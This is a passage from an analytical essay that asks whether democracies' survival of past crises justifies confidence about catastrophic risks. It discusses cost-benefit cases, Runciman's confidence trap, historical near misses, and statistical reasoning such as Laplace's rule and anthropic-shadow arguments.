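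They propose a package of measures including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety. It would cost under 400 billion dollars over the decade. They assume that it would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and then apply the method that American agencies already use for road safety:

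1. At least five people in nine would die in the catastrophe, so lowering its probability by 0.1 points saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average.
2. At 7 million dollars a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, this is worth 1.27 trillion dollars.
3. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, it is worth 646 billion dollars today.

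The package's benefits comfortably exceed its cost, even under these deliberately harsh assumptions about money. The most important assumption is the 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley base on judgement rather than measurement. If their other figures are unchanged, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points. They think 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits several times the cost. Readers who think governments can do almost nothing about these risks will not be convinced.

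The argument for the pandemic measures is firmer, because it doesn't depend on unprecedented events. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If such pandemics have a 1% chance of starting each year, cutting that to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost.

About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans who are already alive, so neglect of future generations or foreigners can't fully explain why the government spends so little. The government is failing to protect its own voters even though the cost of doing so is reasonable by its own rules. That counts against the optimists' hope that electoral incentives will produce an adequate response by default.

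The default would not necessarily end in catastrophe. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, a decade without the package has about a 98% chance of passing without a global catastrophe. The package would reduce the risk from 1.85% to 1.75%, or to 1.35% on their more hopeful assumption, so most of the risk would remain in either case.

### Danger from other countries

A democracy can be safer than an autocracy and still be in great danger. If an autocracy had a 2% chance each year of a disaster that killed a tenth of its people, and a democracy had a quarter of that risk, the democracy would still have a 39% chance of such a disaster within a century. If half of the democracy's risk came from abroad, even perfect government at home would only reduce that chance to 22%.

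Much of the risk comes from abroad. COVID-19 reached democracies that had no say in how officials in Wuhan handled the first cases. A dangerous technology can also spread from a country whose safety rules other governments cannot enforce. A nuclear war could cause famine even in democracies that did not fight in it.

Alliances offer some protection against deliberate attack. An aggressor who might defeat one country may also have to fight its allies, and perhaps face their nuclear weapons. Johnson and Leeds (2011), in *Defense Pacts*, studied the years from 1816 to 2001 and found that states with defensive allies were less likely to be the targets of disputes and no more likely than other states to attack. Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter?*, compared states before and after they formed alliances and found no such protection. States often seek allies when they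 already expect trouble, so it is hard to know how they would have fared without them. Russia's invasions of Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2022 are consistent with deterrence, since neither country belonged to NATO.

A promise to defend an ally can deter an attack, but it can also spread a war if deterrence fails. Britain and France went to war in 1939 because they had guaranteed Poland, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand soon followed. Imagine ten countries that each have a 1% chance of being attacked in a given year. They form an alliance that cuts each country's chance to 0.2%, but all ten will fight if any one of them is attacked. If the attacks are independent, each country's chance of being drawn into a war that year rises from 1% to about 2%.

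| | Without the alliance | With the alliance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one country is at war | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| A given country is at war | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| All ten are at war | practically zero | 2.0% |

The alliance prevents most wars, yet it doubles each member's chance of being in one, because any war that does occur involves every member. It would have to cut the chance of attack tenfold to leave each member no more likely to be at war than before. Members may still gain, because ten countries together are harder to conquer than one. In a nuclear war, though, fighting together may only mean that more of them are destroyed.

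Deterrence also works only on enemies who can choose not to attack, so it doesn't protect against a false alarm, a laboratory leak or the smoke from a war between two other countries.

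## Does having survived past crises justify confidence?

Historians and essayists often treat the established democracies' survival of past wars, depressions and pandemics as a reason to expect that they will come through future dangers too. Written out in steps, the argument from past success is roughly this:

1. Established democracies survived the great dangers of the past century.
2. They survived because elections, courts, markets and a free press led people to notice dangers and respond to them.
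3. These institutions will work about as well against future dangers.
4. Established democracies will therefore probably survive future dangers by default.

The first premise needs an exception for the democracies that Germany conquered in 1940, which regained their freedom because other countries won the war. The second and third premises are harder to judge. The second is that ordinary institutions explain the past survivals, but luck or special effort may explain some of them. The third is uncertain because future dangers may be of a kind that those institutions handle badly.

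### Adams, Goldstein and Salib, and Schubert

Scott Adams, the cartoonist who drew *Dilbert*, made the boldest version of the argument with his Law of Slow-Moving Disasters, according to which people find a way to avoid any disaster they can see coming slowly. A reader's comment under *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* quotes his examples, which are mass hunger, nuclear war, running out of oil and the ruin of the American economy by debt. Other readers objected that the Soviet Union's peaceful collapse surprised almost everyone, so the end of the Cold War is not a good example of people foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it. Adams had also noted that the American deficit was shrinking, but the debt was still growing.

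Adams's law is false if taken literally. Scientists have known since the 1950s that smoking kills, and it still kills more than 7 million people a year. Adams's defenders could reply that smoking would have killed even more without health warnings and taxes, but if preventing a worse outcome is enough to satisfy the law, almost no disaster could be evidence against it.

Goldstein and Salib make a narrower claim about liberal institutions (markets and democratic government). Marx saw real dangers in early industrial society, such as downward pressure on wages and the concentration of wealth and power, and he predicted a crisis that would require a new kind of society. Today wages are far higher than in his time, inequality is lower and political power is more widely spread. Goldstein and Salib think Marx went wrong because he projected the dangers forward without working out how people would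 respond. Competition reduced the early industrial fortunes, the American government broke up Standard Oil, and voters got a welfare state. Nobody could have predicted the details, such as that people who would have mined coal in one century might work as ultrasound technicians in the next.

One of their mechanisms comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich can promise to share their wealth, but the poor expect them to break the promise once the threat has passed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a revolt would be worth 50 a year to the poor and is possible in one year out of five. Even if the rich hand over 100 in every year when a revolt is possible, that averages only 20 a year, so the poor do better by revolting. If the rich instead give them the vote, and the poor use it to collect 60 every year, the poor get more than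 they would by revolting.

This is a plausible account of how democracies avoided revolution, but Marx's failed prediction is a single case, and liberal institutions don't deserve all the credit. Germany created the first national system of compulsory health insurance in 1883 under Bismarck, who was no democrat and wanted to draw workers away from socialism. Trade unions and socialist parties, many of whose members believed Marx, also fought for the reforms that proved him wrong. His warning may therefore have helped prevent the revolution he predicted. Someone who cites his mistake as a reason not to worry is relying on a success that worried people helped bring about. Goldstein and Salib deny that they are arguing for complacency, and say that liberal institutions will have to change, perhaps radically, to keep succeeding.

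Schubert's claim of sleepwalk bias is the most modest, because it is only about forecasters, who he thinks tend to underestimate people's efforts to avert disaster. One cause is that extending a trend is easier than predicting how people will react to it, and another is confusing warnings with forecasts. If Schubert is right, a forecaster who has put a risk at 20% has some reason to lower that estimate, though other considerations might outweigh this reason. He distinguishes his claim from Adams's law, since he accepts that people sometimes do sleepwalk into disaster. He also allows that specialists in existential risk, who have long thought about these questions, may already have corrected for the bias or even overcorrected.

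Readers offered Schubert counterexamples, including the First World War, the sinking of the *Titanic* and the financial crisis of 2008. He replied that these would count against his argument only if observers had wrongly expected somebody to prevent the disaster, and it wasn't clear that they had.

### Seven dangers

The following cases include some favourites of each side.

| Danger | Was it real? | Did people see it? | Who acted? | Default or special effort? | Result |
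|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass hunger (Malthus) | Partly | Yes, from 1798 | Farmers, scientists, parents | Mostly default | Averted so far |
| The Y2K bug | Yes, but its size is disputed | Yes, years ahead | Firms and governments | Mostly default | Averted |
| Loss of the ozone layer | Yes | Yes, from 1974 | Scientists, campaigners, governments, firms | Both | Averted |
| War in 1914 | Yes | Only a few | Diplomats, too late | Default | Happened |
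| Nazi Germany in the 1930s | Yes | Yes, increasingly | Governments, too late | Default | Happened |
| Collapse of Newfoundland's cod | Yes | Yes, in part | Government, too late | Default | Happened |
| Climate change | Yes | Yes | Governments, firms, campaigners | Both | Partly averted |

Thomas Malthus argued that population could double every 25 years while the food supply grew only by a fixed amount. At those rates, after two centuries there would be 256 times as many people but only nine times as much food, so hunger would stop the growth long before then. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), written by a historian of Rome, accepts this logic but rejects the premises. Malthus wrote when British death rates had begun to fall but birth rates had not, and he mistook this temporary phase for a permanent condition. Birth rates later fell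 too, as they have in almost every society that has grown richer and better educated. World population will probably peak at around 10.5 billion later this century, and farmers can already grow enough food for that many people.

The historian finds something like Malthus's mechanism in the past. Wages in Europe tended to fall as the population grew, and rose after the Black Death. But new farming methods, trade and investment usually raised how many people a region could support before its population reached the old limit.

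Little of this required anyone to see a disaster coming. Parents had fewer children for their own reasons, under both dictatorships and elected governments. Some of the increase in food was more deliberate, since the Rockefeller Foundation paid for much of the wheat research that raised harvests in Mexico and Asia. The case is good evidence that societies adapt but weak evidence about democracies in particular.

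Y2K was a fault in programs that stored years as two digits and could therefore mistake 2000 for 1900. Firms and governments spent about $300 billion correcting it, and very little went wrong. The danger was real. In Sheffield, an uncorrected program gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Sceptics point out that countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. That doesn't prove the money was wasted, because those countries may have depended less on old software or used products that suppliers had already fixed for other customers. Conditions for preparing were also unusually good, because everyone knew the exact deadline and a bank that ignored the problem would mainly have hurt itself.

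The rescue of the ozone layer is more impressive, because no single firm or country could have managed it alone. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the gases. Every country has since joined the agreement, and over most of the world the layer should be back to its 1980 state by about 2040. Publicly funded science and diplomacy were part of the default, but environmental groups also campaigned and went to court. Luck played a part too. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that if industry had used bromine instead of chlorine, a hole could have covered the whole world in the 1970s, before chemists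 knew enough to identify the problem.

In 1914, by contrast, Europe's leaders had more than a month between the assassination in Sarajevo and the general war. Diplomats had settled several crises over Morocco and the Balkans in the previous ten years, and investors seem to have expected them to settle this one too, since London bond prices barely moved until late July. This is the kind of counterexample Schubert asked for, because observers overestimated how well leaders would respond. It also suggests that people in 1914 based their confidence on past success.

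The danger from Germany in the 1930s was easier to see. Hitler had published many of his aims, and Churchill and others pressed Britain to rearm. British governments started to rearm, but they and most voters dreaded another war and hoped concessions would prevent one. The Allies eventually stopped Hitler, but the war it took was among the worst disasters in history. A supporter of Adams's law might still call the outcome a success because the Allies won before Hitler could kill everyone he meant to kill.

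Newfoundland's cod fishery is a clearer counterexample. The decline was gradual, an established democracy was in charge, and the remedy was simply to catch fewer fish. Inshore fishermen complained of shrinking catches in the 1980s. Government scientists at first overestimated the stock, and when they advised deep cuts to the catch at the end of the decade, ministers made smaller ones to protect jobs. In 1992 the government had to close the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work, and it did not lift the ban until 2024.

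Climate change is an intermediate case between the ozone layer and the cod. Riley, in *Politics as Theatre*, complains that environmental problems have only worsened since liberal democracy's victory in the Cold War, but this overlooks ozone and how much governments have done about the climate. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, lists the Paris Agreement, net-zero commitments and hundreds of billions of dollars of spending, and concludes that the response is extraordinary but still not enough. That seems fair given UNEP's projections of warming. Sleepwalk bias could explain why some older forecasts were too gloomy, but the climate case does not support Adams's law.

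### Why a list of averted disasters proves little

Three of these disasters happened and three did not, but a different choice of cases would give a different count. Optimists can always find more failed predictions of disaster. Prospect's *Failure is seldom fatal* quotes several from Runciman's book. The West German chancellor Willy Brandt predicted that European democracy would last only 20 or 30 more years. Six years before a revolution overthrew him, the Shah of Iran told an interviewer that in a few years she would see what her "wonderful democracy leads to". People remember such forecasts because they were so wrong, and are less likely to repeat the correct warnings that the Weimar Republic would fail.

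A fair test would start from all warnings, whatever happened afterwards. Suppose a historian collects 200 of them and finds that 120 involved no real danger. Of the 80 real dangers, people averted 50, including 25 that required a special effort, and suffered the other 30.

| What the historian counts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Warnings not followed by disaster | 170 of 200, or 85% |
| Real dangers that people averted | 50 of 80, or 63% |
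| Real dangers that people averted by default | 25 of 80, or 31% |

All three rates describe the same invented history. An optimist who quotes the 85% counts false alarms as evidence that people respond well. The 31% is the relevant figure for judging whether democracies are safe by default. It is also the hardest to estimate, because someone has to judge what would have happened without the special effort.

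Even a complete set of warnings would omit disasters that nobody foresaw, which would make the record look too good. It would also omit dangers that engineers or officials removed before anyone warned of them, which would make the record look too bad. A historian could reduce the bias by choosing newspapers and dates at random and recording every warning before looking up what happened. One of Schubert's readers suggested collecting a representative sample like this, but thought it would be hard. Until someone does, the examples can refute a universal law like Adams's, but they can't show how common sleepwalk bias is.

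### Runciman's confidence trap

Runciman's book *The Confidence Trap* looks at fewer cases and examines how democracies behaved in each. He chose seven years of crisis.

| Year | What people feared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | Germany would win the war | The Allies won but failed to build a lasting peace |
| 1933 | Democracies could not end the Depression | The New Deal restored confidence in America, while Germany became a dictatorship |
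| 1947 | Democracies lacked the discipline for a long struggle with the Soviet Union | The United States adopted containment and kept to it |
| 1962 | Nuclear war over Cuba | Both superpowers withdrew missiles |
| 1974 | Inflation, the oil shock and political scandals would ruin the democracies | They changed economic course and recovered |
| 1989 | Sudden change would bring new dangers | Communism fell in Europe, and the democracies became overconfident |
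| 2008 | The world's financial system would collapse | Governments rescued the banks and left much of the system in place |

Runciman concludes that democracies recover well from crises but are bad at preventing them. In a 2013 Carnegie Council lecture, *The Confidence Trap*, he explained this with an idea from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who studied American democracy in the 1830s. Tocqueville thought that democracies make more mistakes than other states but also correct more of them. In early 1918, many people in the Allied capitals thought elected politicians were no match for Germany's generals. By Runciman's account, the democracies won because they could change course, even adopting autocratic methods temporarily, while the German leadership was stuck with its errors. The same readiness to move on then led them to squander the victory, as voters' attention shifted away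 from President Wilson's hope of making the world safe for democracy.

Citizens who have seen their country muddle through one crisis after another grow complacent and believe it can survive anything. They put off fixing problems, and some take risks they would otherwise avoid. In 2013, Runciman gave the example of American politicians who shut down the government and risked a default on the national debt, assuming that someone would always back down in time.

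If Runciman is right, a democracy can keep surviving crises while its risk of failing rises. Suppose the first crisis has a 2% chance of destroying it, and each survival makes people careless enough to add one percentage point to the risk from the next. The chance of surviving ten crises is then about 51%, compared with 82% if the risk had stayed at 2%. A democracy that survives all ten has a 12% chance of being destroyed by the eleventh, despite its record. Runciman gives no such numbers, and nobody has measured how much carelessness surviving a crisis adds.

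Runciman finds some comfort in the regularity of the pattern, because predictions of doom have often been loudest just as recovery was beginning. But a century is not long, and Athenian democracy, which adapted well for its first hundred years, was gone after two hundred. By the end of his research, he leaned slightly towards pessimism.

### The missile crisis in detail

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 is a good test of this account, because failure might have killed hundreds of millions of people. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, and American spy planes photographed them. King explains in *A dangerous cynicism* that many people had assumed a dictatorship would have the advantage in such a confrontation, because a dictator could bluff and plan without worrying about voters.

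Runciman argues that nuclear weapons reversed this advantage. In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly cannot swerve forces the other to do so. President Kennedy published the photographs and demanded on television that the missiles be removed, so backing down would have badly hurt him with voters, and the midterm elections were only weeks away. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, Runciman thinks these limits on Kennedy's choices "made him harder to outmaneuver".

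The settlement began partly with a misunderstanding. The columnist Walter Lippmann suggested trading the American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Khrushchev wrongly took him to be speaking for the White House. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States could accept the exchange only if the two withdrawals didn't appear to be linked. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles first, and the United States removed its own from Turkey about five months later. Runciman calls this a victory for "democratic inadvertence", though he adds that America avoided catastrophe only by going to the brink of it. He thinks Americans then took their escape as proof of democracy's hidden strength, when they should have asked how they had come so close to war.

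The Nation's *Mistakes Get Made* disputes almost every step. The United States had about nine times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and Kennedy had provoked Khrushchev by backing an invasion of Cuba and putting missiles in Turkey. A few men made the decisions in secret and could only guess what the public wanted. Kennedy needlessly raised the stakes by confronting Khrushchev on television when he could have tried diplomacy, although he later partly redeemed himself by resisting advisers who wanted to invade Cuba.

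The critic's argument seems stronger. A leader who gives up the option of backing down can make an opponent give way, but the result is disastrous if the opponent can't. Suppose each leader independently has a 10% chance of being unable to back down, and war follows only if neither can. The chance of war is 1%. If one leader goes public and raises his own chance to 50%, the chance of war rises to 5%. The crisis ended because of a concession that the government hid from voters, who were left to believe that toughness alone had worked. This gives reason to doubt that democracy saved the world in 1962, but it fits Runciman's view that democracies learn little from surviving.

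### What the critics add

Other critics object to the choice of crises. *runciman review* (2020), a hostile essay, calls the selection arbitrary and says the Allies won in 1918 because they had superior resources, including the world's largest industrial economy and its most extensive empire. We can't tell from one war how much adaptability added to that advantage. In openDemocracy's *Two bob each way on democracy*, the political theorist John Keane asks why Runciman neglects Weimar Germany and Poland, two democracies that did not survive the interwar years.

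Runciman answers that he is writing only about countries where democracy has become entrenched. This is reasonable as long as he doesn't judge whether a democracy is entrenched by whether it survived. Wealth and age, which Treisman used, would be better tests, because researchers can measure them before a crisis begins.

Runciman also tends to write as if democracy took chances and made mistakes. The Nation's reviewer replies that people make policy, and wants to know who had power in each case. This matters for the argument from past success because if democratic institutions kept the peace in 1962, they may do so again, but if Kennedy's personal caution did, a different president might not. Keane adds that Runciman ignores citizens' movements and the many organisations that now watch for trouble, such as Greenpeace, which may make democracies better at preventing crises than they were in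 1918 or 1933. The Omnivore's *The Confidence Trap by David Runciman* quotes the historian Vernon Bogdanor's complaint that the book never explains how democracies can be induced to defend themselves against their enemies.

The thesis is also hard to refute, because Runciman can count a good recovery as evidence of adaptability and a poor one as evidence of complacency. His reading of the record has also changed. In the 2013 lecture he said nobody in their right mind should want a crisis to get worse so that politics could get unstuck. According to the hostile essay, his 2015 afterword concluded that the 2008 crash had been too small to shake democracy out of its rut, and that it would take something more like the Second World War. His account of complacency is plausible, but the seven crises he chose don't establish how strong the effect is.

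### When past success is informative

Past success is most informative about dangers that give people time to correct their mistakes. Schubert lists five conditions that make sleepwalking into catastrophe more likely. The danger may come too fast, be hard to observe, or seem less urgent to voters than their other concerns. Even if people see it in time, conflict or free-riding may stop them from acting, or the problem may be technically harder than they expected.

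Whether a harm grows slowly enough to be stopped depends on how long a response takes. Suppose people first notice a harm when it has reached a tenth of a catastrophic level, and need 20 years to stop it. If the harm doubles every ten years, they have about 33 years and will succeed. If it doubles every five years, they have about 17 and will fail. Delayed effects also reduce the time available. If damage appears 15 years after the actions that cause it, the 33 years shrink to 18, because damage will keep appearing for 15 years after those actions stop. Runciman worries about climate change for this reason. He also thinks some crises now move too quickly for democracies to adapt, and notes that governments at times had only hours to act in 2008.

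Mistakes must also be reversible. Ozone slowly re-forms once the gases are gone, and a country can vote out a bad government, but no one can undo a nuclear war. Feedback must reach the people who can act, and they must gain by acting on it. The cod's decline was slow and fairly visible, and an early cut in fishing would probably have let them recover. But ministers who cut fishing would have lost votes at once, while the benefits would have come years later.

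Crises have also mostly come one at a time, or far enough apart for governments to recover. Runciman lists four basic challenges to a democracy: war, public finance, environmental threats and a plausible rival system. King objects that Runciman treats each in isolation, when the nightmare would be several at once. A government that has borrowed heavily to fight a war has less to spend on a pandemic.

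The record of established democracies is good reason for confidence, though not certainty, that they can get through recessions, most kinds of pollution and corrupt governments. It offers much less reassurance about a false missile alarm that leaves a president a few minutes to decide, or an engineered virus that spreads around the world before doctors identify it. The Cold War included several such false alarms, and in some of them a single officer's doubts may have done more than any election to prevent nuclear war.

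## What can be inferred statistically from survival so far?

Great powers have not fought a nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945. Statisticians can use a record like this to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, but the estimate depends heavily on their prior assumptions. A long run without disaster is good evidence against a very high risk, but it is much less useful for telling a small risk from a tiny one, which is often what optimists and pessimists disagree about.

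### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, starts by treating every possible daily chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If an event has happened in *s* of *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is

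(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This is the same as pretending to have already seen one trial with the event and one without. For nuclear war between great powers, *s* is 0 and *n* is 81, so the chance of such a war next year is 1 in 83, or 1.2%.

If the risk stayed at 1.2% for each of the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, the chance of avoiding war throughout would be 41%. But every peaceful year is new evidence, so the rule gives 1 in 84 for the second year, 1 in 85 for the third, and so on. The chance of no war through 2100 is then

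82/83 × 83/84 × … × 155/156 = 82/156 = 53%

Laplace's starting point is odd for war because it implies that someone in 1945 should have thought a yearly risk above 50% as likely as one below it. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. It is equivalent to adding half a year with such a war and half a year without one to the 81 years observed, which gives a yearly risk of 0.5/82, or 1 in 164. Someone who already believed that such wars are rare might start as if they had seen one in 1,000 years.

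It is also possible to set an upper bound without choosing a prior. If the yearly risk were 3.6%, there would be only a 5% chance of 81 years without a war, so statisticians would exclude any higher constant rate with 95% confidence. (A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of years, which gives 3.7%.)

| Method | Chance of war next year | Chance of no war through 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1 in 83 | 53% |
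| Jeffreys prior | 1 in 164 | 72% |
| Starting as if from one war in 1,000 years | 1 in 1,081 | 94% |
| 95% upper bound | 1 in 28 | 6% |

Every row uses the same evidence. The starting date matters too, because the count begins just after the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which was then a great power. If 1945 counts as a year of nuclear war between great powers, Laplace's estimate doubles to 1 in 42. Whether 1945 should count is debatable, since only one side had nuclear weapons.

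The record is stronger evidence against high yearly risks than against low ones. With a constant yearly risk of 5%, the chance of 81 peaceful years would have been 1.6%, so a rate that high is hard to defend. The chance would have been 92% with a yearly risk of 0.1%, and 99% with 0.01%. These two figures are so close that the record gives almost no reason to prefer one rate to the other, although one is ten times as high.

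All these calculations assume that the risk is the same every year. It was surely higher in 1962 than in 1995, so the record is evidence about the average risk over the period. It doesn't show whether the risk in the coming decades will be closer to that of 1962 or 1995.

### Would anyone be here to count?

A nuclear war would probably have left survivors to record it, but nobody can find human extinction in their own past. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this creates an observation selection effect, which distorts the evidence because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them.

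Imagine 1,000 planets like the Earth, on each of which there is a 50% chance of a gigantic volcanic eruption. Humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. People are therefore alive on 550 planets, and on only 50 of them, or 9%, do geologists find an eruption in the past. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. If *P* is the chance of the event and *Q* is the chance that humanity survives it, the ratio is

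(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

The ratio grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in using history to estimate the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone. They think the problem affects estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, but less where scientists have evidence from beyond the Earth, such as direct counts of asteroids or observations of other galaxies.

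Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no such distortion. Survivors tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel out.

Suppose people look back on 11 periods and find one eruption, which they had a 10% chance of surviving. They want to compare a high rate of one eruption every 2 periods with a low rate of one every 11.

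| Evidence | Chance at the high rate | Chance at the low rate | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | Low, by 281 to 1 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | High, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both facts together | 0.05% | 3.9% | Low, by 72 to 1 |

A statistician who ignored survival and counted one eruption in 11 periods would also get 72 to 1. On Thomas's reading, the factor of 5.5 comes from looking only at the kind of evidence in the second row.

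Thomas supports this with an example about Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would be alive whatever happened on Earth. Jill could have looked through a telescope and found the Earth dead, so no selection effect distorts her evidence, and she should accept the 72 to 1 estimate. Jack knows everything about the Earth's history that Jill knows. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no obvious bearing on the risk from volcanoes, so he should reach the same estimate.

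A critic who treats their own existence as given from the start, rather than as something they have learned, could reject the first row on the grounds that they were bound to find that humanity had survived. The usual analogy is a fishing net with six-inch holes. If you catch only big fish in it, you learn nothing about how many small fish are in the pond. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has big holes. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are evidence that there are no small ones. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and Thomas expects this part of the argument to be controversial. His side nevertheless seems stronger, because people learned how long life has lasted from rocks and fossils, and that discovery is evidence like any other.

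The dispute hardly matters for most of the outcomes that worry citizens of democracies. When a democracy breaks down, its people survive to observe it, so *Q* and the ratio are both 1. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the correction is at most about 0.1%. Some people would also adjust for the smaller number of observers after a war. Even if the war killed 5 billion of today's 8 billion people, this adjustment could raise the estimate by a factor of at most 2.7. The anthropic shadow could hide most of the risk only for extinction or something close to it.

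### Two hundred thousand years of human survival

Humanity has survived far longer than any democracy. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use this record to put an upper bound on the risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including any that scientists have not discovered. If the yearly rate is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long would be 10% if the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, and one in a million if it were 1 in 14,000. They conclude that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

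They also tested whether selection effects could have misled them. Our ancestors may have faced a high risk of extinction, with only the lucky ones surviving long enough to develop science and work out how long they had existed. In a simple model where the ability to do science appears by chance at a constant rate, allowing for this raises the upper bounds by less than a factor of two. If the risk had been very high, the survivors would usually have developed science early and found that their history was short.

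The bias becomes severe only if science always takes nearly the same time to develop, such as 195,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe. Their bounds also fit the fossil record, in which *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years and mass extinctions were tens of millions of years apart. Thomas thinks even their small correction is unnecessary, so both sides accept that natural extinction is very unlikely in any given century.

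This reassurance applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 0.04% of our species' history, so surviving the other 99.96% is no evidence of how dangerous they are. Applying the method that gave 1 in 87,000 a year to only the 81 years of the nuclear age gives a bound of 2.8% a year, over 2,000 times higher. For a five-year-old technology, the bound is 37% a year.

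Some natural dangers have changed as well. Air travel can spread a new disease worldwide, and a government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack. We can still use the old record to test claims about such dangers. A claim that a natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year implies that modern conditions have made the risk at least 14 times as high as it used to be.

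### Near misses

Since the nuclear record contains no wars between great powers, researchers also look at how often one nearly began. The two best-known cases are the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and a Soviet false alarm in 1983.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war that year at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if only 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, those odds would imply that the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious bound on the natural risk.

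On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

A pessimist can say that peace depended on two men who might easily have been off duty. An optimist can answer that the Soviet armed forces had put people in those positions so that someone would check, and that Petrov's superiors could still have rejected the alarm if he had passed it on. The yearly risk of nuclear war is the number of near misses per year multiplied by the average chance that one leads to nuclear war. Eighty-one years without a nuclear war put an upper limit on this product, but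 not on either number separately.

Suppose historians find ten near misses. If each had a one in three chance of causing war, the lower end of Kennedy's range, the chance of surviving all ten was under 2%. At 5% each it was 60%, and at 0.1% each it was 99%. So the more near misses historians find, the harder it is to believe that all of them were as dangerous as Kennedy's estimate would imply. But this still leaves a wide range of possible risks for each near miss, and even small risks can add up to a large one over many near misses.

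More detailed records could help, though they can still leave the risk uncertain. Suppose a warning system produces 1,000 false alarms, of which automatic checks stop 990 and duty officers stop the last ten. If officers make a mistake one time in ten, they have a 35% chance of getting all ten right. If they make a mistake one time in a thousand, the chance is 99%. Ten good decisions fit both error rates fairly well, but the chance that officers miss at least one of the next ten false alarms that reach them is 65% at the first rate and 1% at the second.

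A government could narrow down the error rate by giving 300 officers an exercise that they couldn't tell from a real alarm. If none made a mistake, the rate would probably be below 1%. Historians would also want to know how many false alarms there were in total, which check stopped each one, and whether a single fault could disable several checks at once. It would suggest fragility if many alarms reached the last check and stopped there only because someone broke the rules, and working safeguards if most stopped early for reasons that didn't depend on who was on duty.

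Near misses can also change later risk. After the missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link, which should have made later crises safer, but Runciman's account of complacency suggests that an escape can also make people careless. Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that declassified archives and retired officials' testimony have revealed many alarming incidents, but that scholars still dispute how close the world came to nuclear war.

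### Has war declined?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of almost every kind has declined, and that the absence of war between great powers since 1945 is part of this trend. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb replied that the data on war cannot support this conclusion, because very large wars are so rare that several decades without one are unremarkable.

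Their objection depends on war deaths having a heavy tail, which means that extreme values are far more common than they would be on a bell curve. Adult heights roughly follow a bell curve, so no adult is ten times as tall as another. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) covers 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, with battle deaths ranging from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to over 16.6 million in the Second World War. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson discovered the pattern in the last century. As *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* explains, the frequency of wars falls as a power of their severity, so a single formula describes both small wars and catastrophic ones.

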